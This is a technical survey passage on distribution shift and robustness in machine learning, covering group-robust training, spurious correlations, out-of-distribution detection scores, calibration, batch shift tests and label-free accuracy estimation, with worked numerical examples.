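Clustering a network's internal features may not reveal the groups it fails on, even with a better algorithm. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a scanner produced an image. Internal features may therefore contain little trace of the difference that causes the errors. Hospital records may not help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always follow the attributes available to developers, and the X-rays that OODSelect selected also shared no obvious attribute.

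Protecting the known groups can even harm an unknown one. Suppose two known groups each make up 45% of patients and an unlabelled group makes up 10%:

| Classifier | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Error, unlabelled group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | 15% | 11.4% |
| B | 8% | 9% | 40% | 11.7% |

If we compare error rates, ERM chooses A. Group DRO chooses B because its error on the worst known group is 9%, against 12% for A. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proved a general result of this kind. However a population is divided into groups, there is at least one group for which one of two things happens if it is omitted. Either ERM's solution is also optimal for group DRO, or there is a group DRO solution that does worse than ERM on the omitted group. The theorem does not imply that every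 omitted group does worse.

### Neglected groups and wrong labels

Some methods try to protect groups without knowing what they are. One minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss. If every group makes up at least α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR. But a high loss can come from a rare case or a wrong label, as with the albino deer and the mislabelled dog, and the two need opposite treatment.

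In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 examples, 50 belong to a neglected group and have a loss of 2, 20 have wrong labels and a loss of 4, and the rest have a loss of 0.1. CVaR trains on the 5% of examples with the highest loss, which here are the 20 with wrong labels and 30 from the neglected group. Wrong labels therefore make up 2% of the data but 40% of the examples that CVaR trains on.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. CVaR was less accurate than ERM, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. Both problems largely disappeared when the researchers removed the 1,000 training examples that ERM models fitted worst, about a fifth of the total. Some of these may have been difficult examples with correct labels, so a second test is more convincing. When they randomly flipped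 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got only slightly worse, but CVaR again became inaccurate and unstable.

The DORO method sorts each training batch by loss, discards the fraction ε with the highest loss, and applies CVaR to the rest. With ε = 2% in the imaginary dataset, it would discard the 20 mislabeled examples, and the 5% of remaining examples with the highest loss would all come from the neglected group. But if the mislabeled examples had a loss of 1 instead of 4, DORO would discard 20 members of the neglected group and train on 19 of the mislabeled examples.

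| Method | Worst-group accuracy, COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

DORO's clearest gain was on CelebA. On CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Zhai and colleagues also chose the best version of each model using group labels in the validation set, the labelled data held back for comparing versions. They tried several ways of choosing without group labels and found none satisfactory. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and its filter can fail even on the simple task of estimating an average from contaminated data.

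### Clustering by gradient

Loss is a single number, so it can't show whether two examples are difficult for the same reason. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, therefore used each example's gradient, the change in parameters that would best reduce its loss. For logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives a probability p for class 1, the gradient is

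(p − y) × (x, 1)

where x is the list of features and y is the label, 0 or 1. If y = 1 and p = 0.98, the gradient is the feature list multiplied by −0.02, which is close to zero. If p = 0.05, the multiplier is −0.95. Examples the classifier gets right therefore bunch together near zero, while its mistakes stay spread out according to their features. Members of a neglected group have similar features and similar errors, so they form a cluster. Randomly mislabelled examples are more likely to be isolated.

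GRASP uses a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and treats isolated points as outliers. It discards the outliers and uses the clusters as group labels for group DRO. On Waterbirds, GRASP's groups had an agreement score of 0.75 with the true groups, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The same algorithm applied to ordinary image features scored 0.04.

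Groups that matched the true ones more closely did not always produce a better classifier. On clean Waterbirds images, GRASP's worst-group accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 60.8% for ERM, 58.9% for DORO and 86.7% for group DRO with the true groups. George, another method, reached 75.2% even though its groups agreed much less with the true ones than GRASP's did. On CivilComments, the reported worst-group accuracy was 68.0% for GRASP and 46.6% for ERM. However, Zeng and colleagues give exactly the same worst-group and average figures for GRASP on a contaminated version of Waterbirds, so at least one of these results is probably a copying error.

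GRASP's outlier detection also relies on wrong labels being scattered. If an annotator makes consistent mistakes, the mislabeled examples could form a dense cluster of collective outliers. GRASP would then treat the cluster as a neglected group, and group DRO would give it more weight.

### The 2023 comparison of 20 methods

By 2023, researchers had proposed many methods for improving worst-group accuracy, mostly tested on a few datasets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 of them on 12 datasets and trained over 10,000 models. They described an image by its core features c, such as an animal's shape, and its attributes a, such as the background. Bayes' rule then gives

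P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

An attribute can mislead a classifier through the middle factor. Suppose an animal is so blurred that its shape fits a cow and a camel equally well, and 95% of such cows but 5% of such camels stand on grass. For "cow", the middle factor is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 on grass and 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 on sand. The probability of "cow" is therefore 95% on grass and 5% on sand.

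The comparison covered four kinds of subpopulation problem. The main results come from the hardest setting, where the methods had no group labels for training or validation and those that needed groups used the classes instead. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers retrained only the final classifying layer on balanced data:

| Problem | Change from ERM |
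|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance (some classes are rare) | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance (some attributes are rare) | 0.0 |
| Attributes absent from training | −0.4 |

The other methods showed a similar pattern, often helping with the first two problems but helping little with the third and not at all with the fourth. Over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ERM and 66.2% for the best method, which also retrains the last layer.

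Yang and colleagues also found a partial solution for choosing a model without group labels. On six representative datasets, picking the version with the best accuracy on its worst class gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when picking by average accuracy.

However, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the precision for the class where it is lowest. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 30 of them and wrongly flags 20 healthy people. Another finds 45 but wrongly flags 155. Accuracy on the worse-served group rises from 60% (the ill) to 84% (the healthy), while the precision of a positive result falls from 60% to 22.5%. Which model is better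 depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

### Spurious correlations in vision-language models

Nobody can list every group in a web-scale training set, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those attributions. For example, a model might answer that the weather is rainy because somebody is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visible. The researchers then generated pictures with and without the misleading feature, and kept the 124 questions for which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

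On these 124 questions, all 15 models tested scored between 15% and 38%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored 64% to 85%. GPT-4o's low score is unsurprising because the researchers selected questions it had got wrong, but the low scores of other companies' models suggest that the same cues mislead them too. Even on the generated pictures, which were simpler, the best score was 51.5%. The test can't measure how common such errors are, since only about 1% of GPT-4o's mistakes passed every filter. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

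A warning in the prompt about misleading features raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16% to 42%. Further training on generated examples had a larger effect, raising one Qwen model from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds of spurious correlation absent from that training, but it lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that models depend on such shortcuts for some of their ordinary accuracy, which is plausible because umbrellas usually do indicate rain. The model may also have learned a new shortcut of rejecting the tempting answer, which was wrong in every generated example. Mixing ordinary questions into the training reduced the loss on them to about 7 points, and the model then scored 64.8% on the misleading ones.

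### Correcting shortcuts with little data

Waterbirds has a balanced validation set, so it is easy to see whether a method has helped the rare groups. A hospital with a few hundred images is unlikely to have such a set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) therefore compared correction methods on small datasets where the spurious correlation was very strong and also present in the validation data.

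The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). It alters training images just enough to reverse the classifier's answer, then uses the altered images to teach the classifier which features matter. CFKD was also the only correction method in the study that did not need group labels. The study's comparison of methods is limited because Bender helped develop CFKD, and because the researchers applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut instead of using it from the start of training, as is normal.

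For the other methods, Delzer and Bender tried to get group labels automatically by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each answer. This worked poorly when the features were complex or the rare groups were tiny. Choosing between models was also unreliable. For example, if a rare group has only five validation images, about 36% of the time a model with a true accuracy of 60% on that group will score at least as well as one with a true accuracy of 80%.

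### When a spurious correlation can be removed

Another approach compares data from several environments, such as hospitals or farms, and keeps only the features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. It can't work if the spurious correlation is also the same everywhere. If 95% of cows stand on grass at every farm, the method has no basis for keeping the animal's shape and dropping the grass.

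Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, made this precise for a simplified linear model with normally distributed features. Let γ measure how much the spurious features differ between environments, E the number of environments, d the number of features and k the number of dimensions that the dependable features span. The number of examples needed from each environment is then proportional to

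k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

Multiplying by E gives the total, which depends on γ but not on E. Adding more environments of the same kind therefore reduces the number of examples needed from each, but not the total. Doubling the difference between environments cuts the total to a quarter. If the formula applied to the farms, a pair where 95% and 60% of cows stand on grass would need 1/49 as many examples as a pair with 95% and 90%. The formula also holds only if all the spurious features vary across environments. For example, data from ten hospitals with different patients but the same scanner can't be used to determine the scanner's effect.

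Even when varied data contain enough information to identify the dependable feature, finding it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues constructed tasks where an exhaustive search could find this feature from a reasonable number of examples, but would take exponentially long. They proved that no fast algorithm can reliably solve these tasks if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. They designed the tasks as worst cases, so photographs and X-rays may well be easier.

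## Can unfamiliar data be noticed without labels?

Software can often detect a large change in the data without labels, but it tends to miss small changes and rare outliers. It can score how unfamiliar each input looks, test whether a batch of inputs differs from earlier data, or estimate a classifier's accuracy on the new data. These scores and accuracy estimates are least reliable when the classifier is confidently wrong, which often happens when it relies on a spurious correlation.

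### Scores for a single input

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a number z_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The simplest detection score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is also the classifier's confidence in its answer. A detector using this score flags an input when the MSP falls below a threshold. The energy score, as *BootOOD* (2025) describes it, instead uses the "log-sum-exp" of the logits, ln Σ exp(z_j).

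Suppose a network trained only on cats and dogs gives a photograph of a cat the logits 6 (cat) and 2 (dog), and gives a photograph of a fox the logits 2 and −2. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 98.2% for both, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. The log-sum-exp is 6.02 for the cat and 2.02 for the fox, so the energy score can separate them.

Other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before the logits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the Mahalanobis score as

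s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

where e(x) is the feature list for input x, μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and Σ describes how much the features vary within classes. The score is therefore lower the farther an input lies from its nearest class centre, and distance counts for more in directions where familiar data vary little. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another, independent feature has one of 0.5, a displacement of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 16 in the second.

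### AUROC and the false positive rate

Two numbers commonly summarise how well a score works. One is the AUC from the previous section, also called the AUROC, with in-distribution inputs as the positive cases and OOD inputs as the negative ones. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

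The other number is the false positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95. Researchers set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, then measure the share of OOD inputs that also pass. A "positive" here is an input accepted as familiar, so a false positive is an outlier the detector missed.

Neither number depends on how common outliers are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. The table assumes 10,000 inputs and a detector with an FPR95 of 30%:

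| Share of outliers | Outliers caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,100 of 3,000 | 350 | 86% |
| 5% | 350 of 500 | 475 | 42% |
| 1% | 70 of 100 | 495 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 500 | 1.4% |

If 1% of inputs are outliers, only 17% of alarms at this threshold would be correct, even if the detector caught every outlier. A lower threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more outliers. The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on the share of outliers, so *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) considers it particularly informative when outliers are rare. In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert (2019) cite studies in which operators who received too many false alarms began to ignore the alarms or switched them off.

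On difficult tests, current detectors have an FPR95 well above 30%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's validation set. The best supervised model it tested, based on the large DINOv3 network, had an FPR95 of 64.4%, and a ResNet-50 had 80.2%. In 10,000 images with 1% outliers, the DINOv3 model would catch about 36 of the 100 outliers and raise 495 false alarms.

### Confidence under distribution shift

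MSP would be more useful if a network's confidence fell whenever its accuracy did. A network is calibrated if, for example, it is right on about 900 of the 1,000 images for which its confidence is 90%. Researchers often measure departures from this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence and calculating the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. If 600 answers have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 93%, and another 400 have 70% and 60%, the ECE is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 percentage points.

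Good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration after a shift. In a large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration got worse for every method they tried as the shift grew stronger. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number chosen on in-distribution data, worked well on that data but clearly less well than an ensemble of several networks when the shift was large. The same pattern appears in D'Amour and colleagues' copies of an eye-disease network, which had similar calibration on familiar cameras but not on a new one.

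A classifier's confidence can even rise as data become less familiar. Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, trained a network to classify Amazon book reviews from 2005 as positive or negative. When they tested it on reviews from each later year up to 2014, its average confidence gradually increased. Later reviews were shorter and used more adjectives, and their features lay farther from the boundary between the two classes.

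As a result, MSP did worse than chance at detecting the later reviews, while the Mahalanobis score detected them. The reverse happened with a network trained to classify gender from the faces of 26-year-olds. The faces of younger people moved towards the boundary between the classes without leaving the region of familiar features, so MSP detected them and the Mahalanobis score did not. Both scores worked on hand X-rays with altered brightness. A developer who doesn't know which way the data will move can't tell which score to use.

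### Detectors that miss some kinds of shift

Most research on OOD detection has tested whether detectors notice new classes. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader benchmark called BROAD. Its OOD data also include adversarial attacks, computer-generated images, heavily corrupted images and photographs that show objects from two ImageNet classes at once. The last kind can be dangerous because a system that looks for weapons might label a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat".

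The table shows the AUROC of some detectors for a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet:

| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Generated images | Corruptions | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Energy | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
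| Combination of scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The energy score was excellent at detecting new classes but little better than chance at detecting attacks. The Mahalanobis score detected attacks and corruptions better when it used every layer of the network, but then pictures with two objects scored as more familiar than ordinary ones about three times out of four.

The combination in the last row learns which sets of scores are normal for familiar images and flags unusual sets. The best such combination had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the best single detector. With a ResNet-50, the average rose only from 0.72 to 0.74, and no detector exceeded 0.82 on new classes.

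How well a detector works also depends on how the classifier was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Many detectors worked well with the standard training recipe and worse with others. A network's accuracy on ordinary data did not reliably predict how well detectors could identify outliers.

### Outliers with a familiar background

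A classifier that relies on the background may be confident about a picture that contains the right background and no relevant object. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with the Waterbirds images. They trained networks with different shares of birds on the matching background, and then showed them landscapes without birds. For comparison, they used unrelated images, such as house numbers and indoor scenes. With the energy score, the FPR95 was:

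| Birds on the matching background | Landscapes without birds | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

With 90% of birds on the matching background, the detector missed about three quarters of the empty landscapes. The networks usually labelled these landscapes by their background, calling 93.9% of the water scenes waterbirds when 70% of birds were on the matching background. Even without a spurious correlation (first row), the detector missed 60% of the landscapes, so much of the difficulty must come from their resemblance to the training images. The correlation raised the miss rate by about 14 points for landscapes, roughly the standard deviation between training runs, and by 32 points for unrelated images.

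The Mahalanobis score improved detection of unrelated images much more than detection of the empty landscapes. With 70% of birds on the matching background, it cut the FPR95 from 47.5% with MSP to 0.8% for unrelated images, but only from 74.7% to 69.4% for the landscapes. Ming and colleagues found a similar gap in celebrity photographs, where most people with grey hair in the training set were men. The networks classified 86.5% of bald men as having grey hair.

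### Do the scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas can't fix these failures. MSP and energy measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and the Mahalanobis score measures whether an input has unusual features. Neither property reliably shows whether the input came from a different distribution, which is what OOD detection is meant to determine.

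A network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but when it was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis score detected them as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them nearly the same features. A familiar picture can also have an uncertain label. Confidence-based scores had an AUROC of only around 0.6 when separating ImageNet pictures that had several valid labels from OOD pictures.

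To see how much information the features contained, the researchers trained a linear classifier, the oracle, on labelled examples of both familiar and OOD features. A real detector would not have the OOD examples. Even the oracle could not fully separate the hardest OOD sets from the familiar data, and the researchers call its remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might have done better with the same features, and a different network would have different features. Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle. The Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 points on average when the researchers kept only the most useful directions in the features, but the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

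The mixture formula from the first section shows what is missing. If a share ε of inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution R and the rest from P, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(OOD | x) = εR(x) / ((1 − ε)P(x) + εR(x))

Suppose a fraction ε = 0.02 of inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), with familiar inputs drawn from a distribution P and OOD inputs from a distribution R. An input that is 100 times as likely under R as under P then has a 67% chance of being OOD, while one that is a tenth as likely under R as under P has a 0.2% chance. Calculating these chances requires knowing both distributions, but familiar data contain information only about P.

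A perfect model of P therefore doesn't solve the problem. In an example from the paper, familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that scores each input by its true probability density under P has an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong model that puts the mean of P far below zero has an AUROC of 0.921, because it assigns lower density to larger numbers, which happens to be the right ranking for this R.

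Several common remedies also had drawbacks. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a chosen set of outliers, improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of known classes. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the outliers used in training resembled the later ones. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice. Some scores rely on uncertainty about the network's parameters, but that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though outliers remain just as possible.

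### Replies to the argument

Some of the failures come from faulty benchmarks. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, for a detector on scanned documents. The test treated memos as OOD, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training and reference data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

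However, in 19 settings without this fault, detectors that lacked OOD labels still didn't match a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and OOD data. That classifier separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. Balachandran presents the work as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, which this second result supports.

Others attribute the failure to the features. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a network trained on a single domain, such as satellite images, discards the information that identifies the domain. Recognizing that an input is a satellite image doesn't help the network predict the labels. The proposed remedy is to add features from a representation that keeps this information. That could help a satellite classifier reject a photograph of a cat, but new classes within the same domain are harder to detect, and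 *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes this problem as largely unsolved.

Training on more varied data helps, but only to a degree. Even with a large network pretrained on internet-scale images, Li and colleagues' oracle had an error of over 5% on a difficult set, and the best ordinary detector did worse.

Vision-language models can also help detect unfamiliar images by comparing them with words for things outside the known classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, adding such words improved detection for six of eight models, by 1.4 to 8.7 points. The results depended heavily on the choice of words, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that an "anything else" class needs suitable examples.

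One can also question the goal. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate the detection of OOD inputs and of ordinary mistakes together. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer has good reason to check it when the label is in doubt, even if the picture is familiar. By that standard, flagging an image that shows both a knife and a hat is a success. This defence doesn't help with confident mistakes, such as the dog that a network calls a cat.

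### Why some changes are visible only in a batch

Some unfamiliar data can't be detected by testing one input at a time. If a camera freezes and sends the same ordinary photograph a thousand times, each image is one that the camera could have taken on a normal day. Sun and Lampert give the example of a supermarket where customers suddenly buy only cheap products. Every purchase is normal, but the expensive ones are missing. In statistics, such groups are called collective outliers, and finding them requires comparing inputs with one another or with a record of past data.

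Batches also help when each input gives only weak evidence. Let TV be the total variation distance between the confidence scores on familiar and new data, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of scores. For any test based on one image's score,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV

Sun and Lampert estimated that TV was below 0.2 for all five networks they studied when the unfamiliar data were photographs of ten animals absent from ImageNet. A test that allows 1% false alarms could therefore catch at most 21% of these photographs. If many photographs arrive together, a test can detect the change from their combined scores even though it can't from any single score.

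### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on confidences

Sun and Lampert's method, KS(conf), works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on familiar images and record its confidence in each answer. Let F(z) be the share of these confidences that are at most z.
2. For each new batch of m images, replace every confidence z with F(z). If nothing has changed, the results should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Find the largest gap between the batch's cumulative distribution and an even spread.
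4. Raise an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold of about √(ln(2/α) / 2m), where α is the chosen false alarm rate.

With α = 1%, the threshold is 0.16 for a batch of 100 images and 0.05 for a batch of 1,000. Suppose the network is normally more than 90% confident on 60% of images, but in a new batch on 75%. If this gap of 0.15 is the largest at any confidence level, it would raise an alarm with 1,000 images but not with 100.

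A frozen camera is particularly easy to detect because all the values of F(z) are the same. The largest gap is therefore at least 0.5, while the threshold for 30 images is 0.30. Batches of about 30 images were enough in the experiments.

Sun and Lampert compared KS(conf) with simpler tests, using batches of 1,000 images and a false alarm rate of 1%. KS(conf) detected essentially every change they tried. A test for low average confidence completely missed batches of bobcats, blue whales, seals and sheep. The networks were more confident about bobcats than about ordinary ImageNet pictures, although bobcats were not among their classes. Detecting some harder changes required batches of 1,000 to 5,000 images.

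The false alarm rate α matters when a test runs continually. An hourly test with α = 1% raises a false alarm about every four days. Lowering α to 0.01% extends the interval to about 14 months and raises the threshold for 1,000 images only from 0.05 to 0.07. These figures assume that images in a batch are independent, but successive video frames are not.

Rare outliers are still hard to detect this way. If a share ε of the batch comes from R, the cumulative distribution of confidence can differ from the familiar one by at most ε. Even if R produces completely different confidences, this gap exceeds the threshold for α = 1% only when m is larger than about 2.65/ε², which is 265 images for ε = 10% and about 6,600 for ε = 2%. Scoring each input separately would find such distinctive outliers sooner.

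### Comparing two samples

Tests for unfamiliar data can use summaries other than confidence. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many ways to test whether two samples of images come from the same distribution. The best method overall applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of the classifier's class probabilities. With ten classes, this takes ten tests, so to keep the overall false-alarm rate to at most 5%, the method raises an alarm only if at least one test gives a p-value of 0.5% or less.

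The classifier's outputs are well suited to finding label shift. The spam filter from the first section catches 95% of spam and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate mail, so it flags 52.5% of messages when half are spam and 86.5% when 90% are. If P(x | y) stays the same, the share it flags must change whenever the share of spam does. Rabanser and colleagues found that the outputs also revealed many other shifts, although those shifts are not guaranteed to change the outputs.

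They altered images of digits and small objects in various ways and counted how often the test noticed:

| Change to the new data | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Affecting 10% of images | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Affecting all images | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

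Another approach is to train a second network, called a domain classifier, to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than guessing on images it was not trained on, the distributions differ. This approach needed more data than the tests on class probabilities. With 100 images, it detected 21% of the changes, compared with 47% for those tests.

A detected shift may be harmless. The tests found a difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. In another experiment, they detected that objects had been photographed from new angles, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

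To find out whether a shift does harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking the original classifier's answers on them. This takes far fewer labels than a full test set. Because the method selects unusual images, low accuracy on them indicates a problem with some of the data but is not a fair estimate of accuracy on all of it.

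### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer may want to know how accurate a classifier is on new data, as well as whether the data have changed. **Average thresholded confidence** (ATC) estimates this accuracy without labels for the new data. It uses labelled familiar data to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of answers above the threshold equals the classifier's accuracy on those data. The estimate for new data is the share of answers above the same threshold. For example, if accuracy on familiar images is 90% and 90% of them have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 78% of new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The method fails if the classifier becomes more confident while making more mistakes.

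Another method measures **agreement between models**, which doesn't require labels. For many shifts where accuracy on the line holds, the agreement rates of pairs of models also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and offset. A developer can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy. However, models that rely on the same spurious correlation may agree on wrong answers.

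*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison here, tested ten methods for estimating accuracy on 29 OOD datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy across models. A value of 1 means the method put the models in the right order, even if its estimates are far off, such as 90%, 91% and 92% for models that score 50%, 60% and 70%. The last column of the table counts the methods that scored above 0.7.

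| OOD data | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 of 10 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour images) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

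The methods did best on synthetic corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often. ATC and agreement were among the four best methods overall, but no method worked in every case. On Camelyon17, where accuracy on the line already did not hold, agreement tended to rank the better models lower.

### Failures on groups with spurious correlations

The results were worst on the last three datasets, where the test images all came from the group on which classifiers are usually least accurate, such as blond men in CelebA. Yu and colleagues suggest that classifiers are overconfident about such groups. A classifier that has learned to associate blond hair with women may predict with high confidence that a blond man isn't blond, so methods based on confidence count the mistake as a correct answer.

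As a check, they estimated accuracy separately for each of seven classes in PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These groups had no strong spurious correlation, and five methods had average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 on them. The same five methods averaged about 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on the chest X-rays.

Spurious correlations may not explain all of it. PACS differs from the other datasets in many ways, and the CelebA group contains only 180 images, too few to rank models of similar accuracy reliably. Each of the three worst groups also contains only one class. One of the other methods estimates accuracy by comparing the classes a model predicts with the class frequencies in familiar data. In the Waterbirds group, a perfect model would label every bird a waterbird, and this method would treat that mismatch as a sign of low accuracy.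 Its rank correlation there was −0.96, so it ranked the models in almost exactly the reverse order, which reflects the one-class test more than overconfidence.

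## Do the same failures appear in hospitals, wildlife monitoring and other real uses?

Yes, classifiers have lost accuracy at new hospitals, at new camera sites and on data from later years, and several medical classifiers relied on signs of where an image came from. It is much less clear how often this happens, because the best-known collections of real shifts include only datasets on which accuracy fell. Most of the evidence also comes from tests on stored data, not systems in daily use.

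### Why real data are harder to interpret

Many things change together in real data, whereas researchers using a constructed test such as ImageNet-C know what they changed. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* (2026) trained models on tissue slides from the Carolina Breast Cancer Study and tested them on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an archive with samples from more than 140 institutions. Patients in the first group were younger on average (51.5 years versus 58.6) and more often Black (52% versus 16%). If a model does worse on the second group, the cause could be differences in the patients, the laboratories or both.

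Labels can also arrive late. A hospital that predicts whether a patient will return within 15 days has to wait 15 days to check, and a cancer may take years to recur. By then the scanners or the patients may have changed again.

A lower score on new data doesn't prove that the shift caused the loss, because the new data may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a network trained to locate heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and then tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the new fields, the task is harder for any network. Where they could, the researchers kept the test images fixed and compared two networks, one trained only on the original data and one trained partly on data from the new setting. On the wheat images, the first scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%, so at least 13 points of the loss came from the training data rather than from harder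 images.

The same check can also rule out distribution shift as the cause. Koh and colleagues studied records of pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Models that predicted who had a weapon were much less accurate for some racial groups and places than for others, but training specifically on the groups and places with the lowest accuracy did not narrow the gaps. They suspect that the records for those groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

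### Results on WILDS

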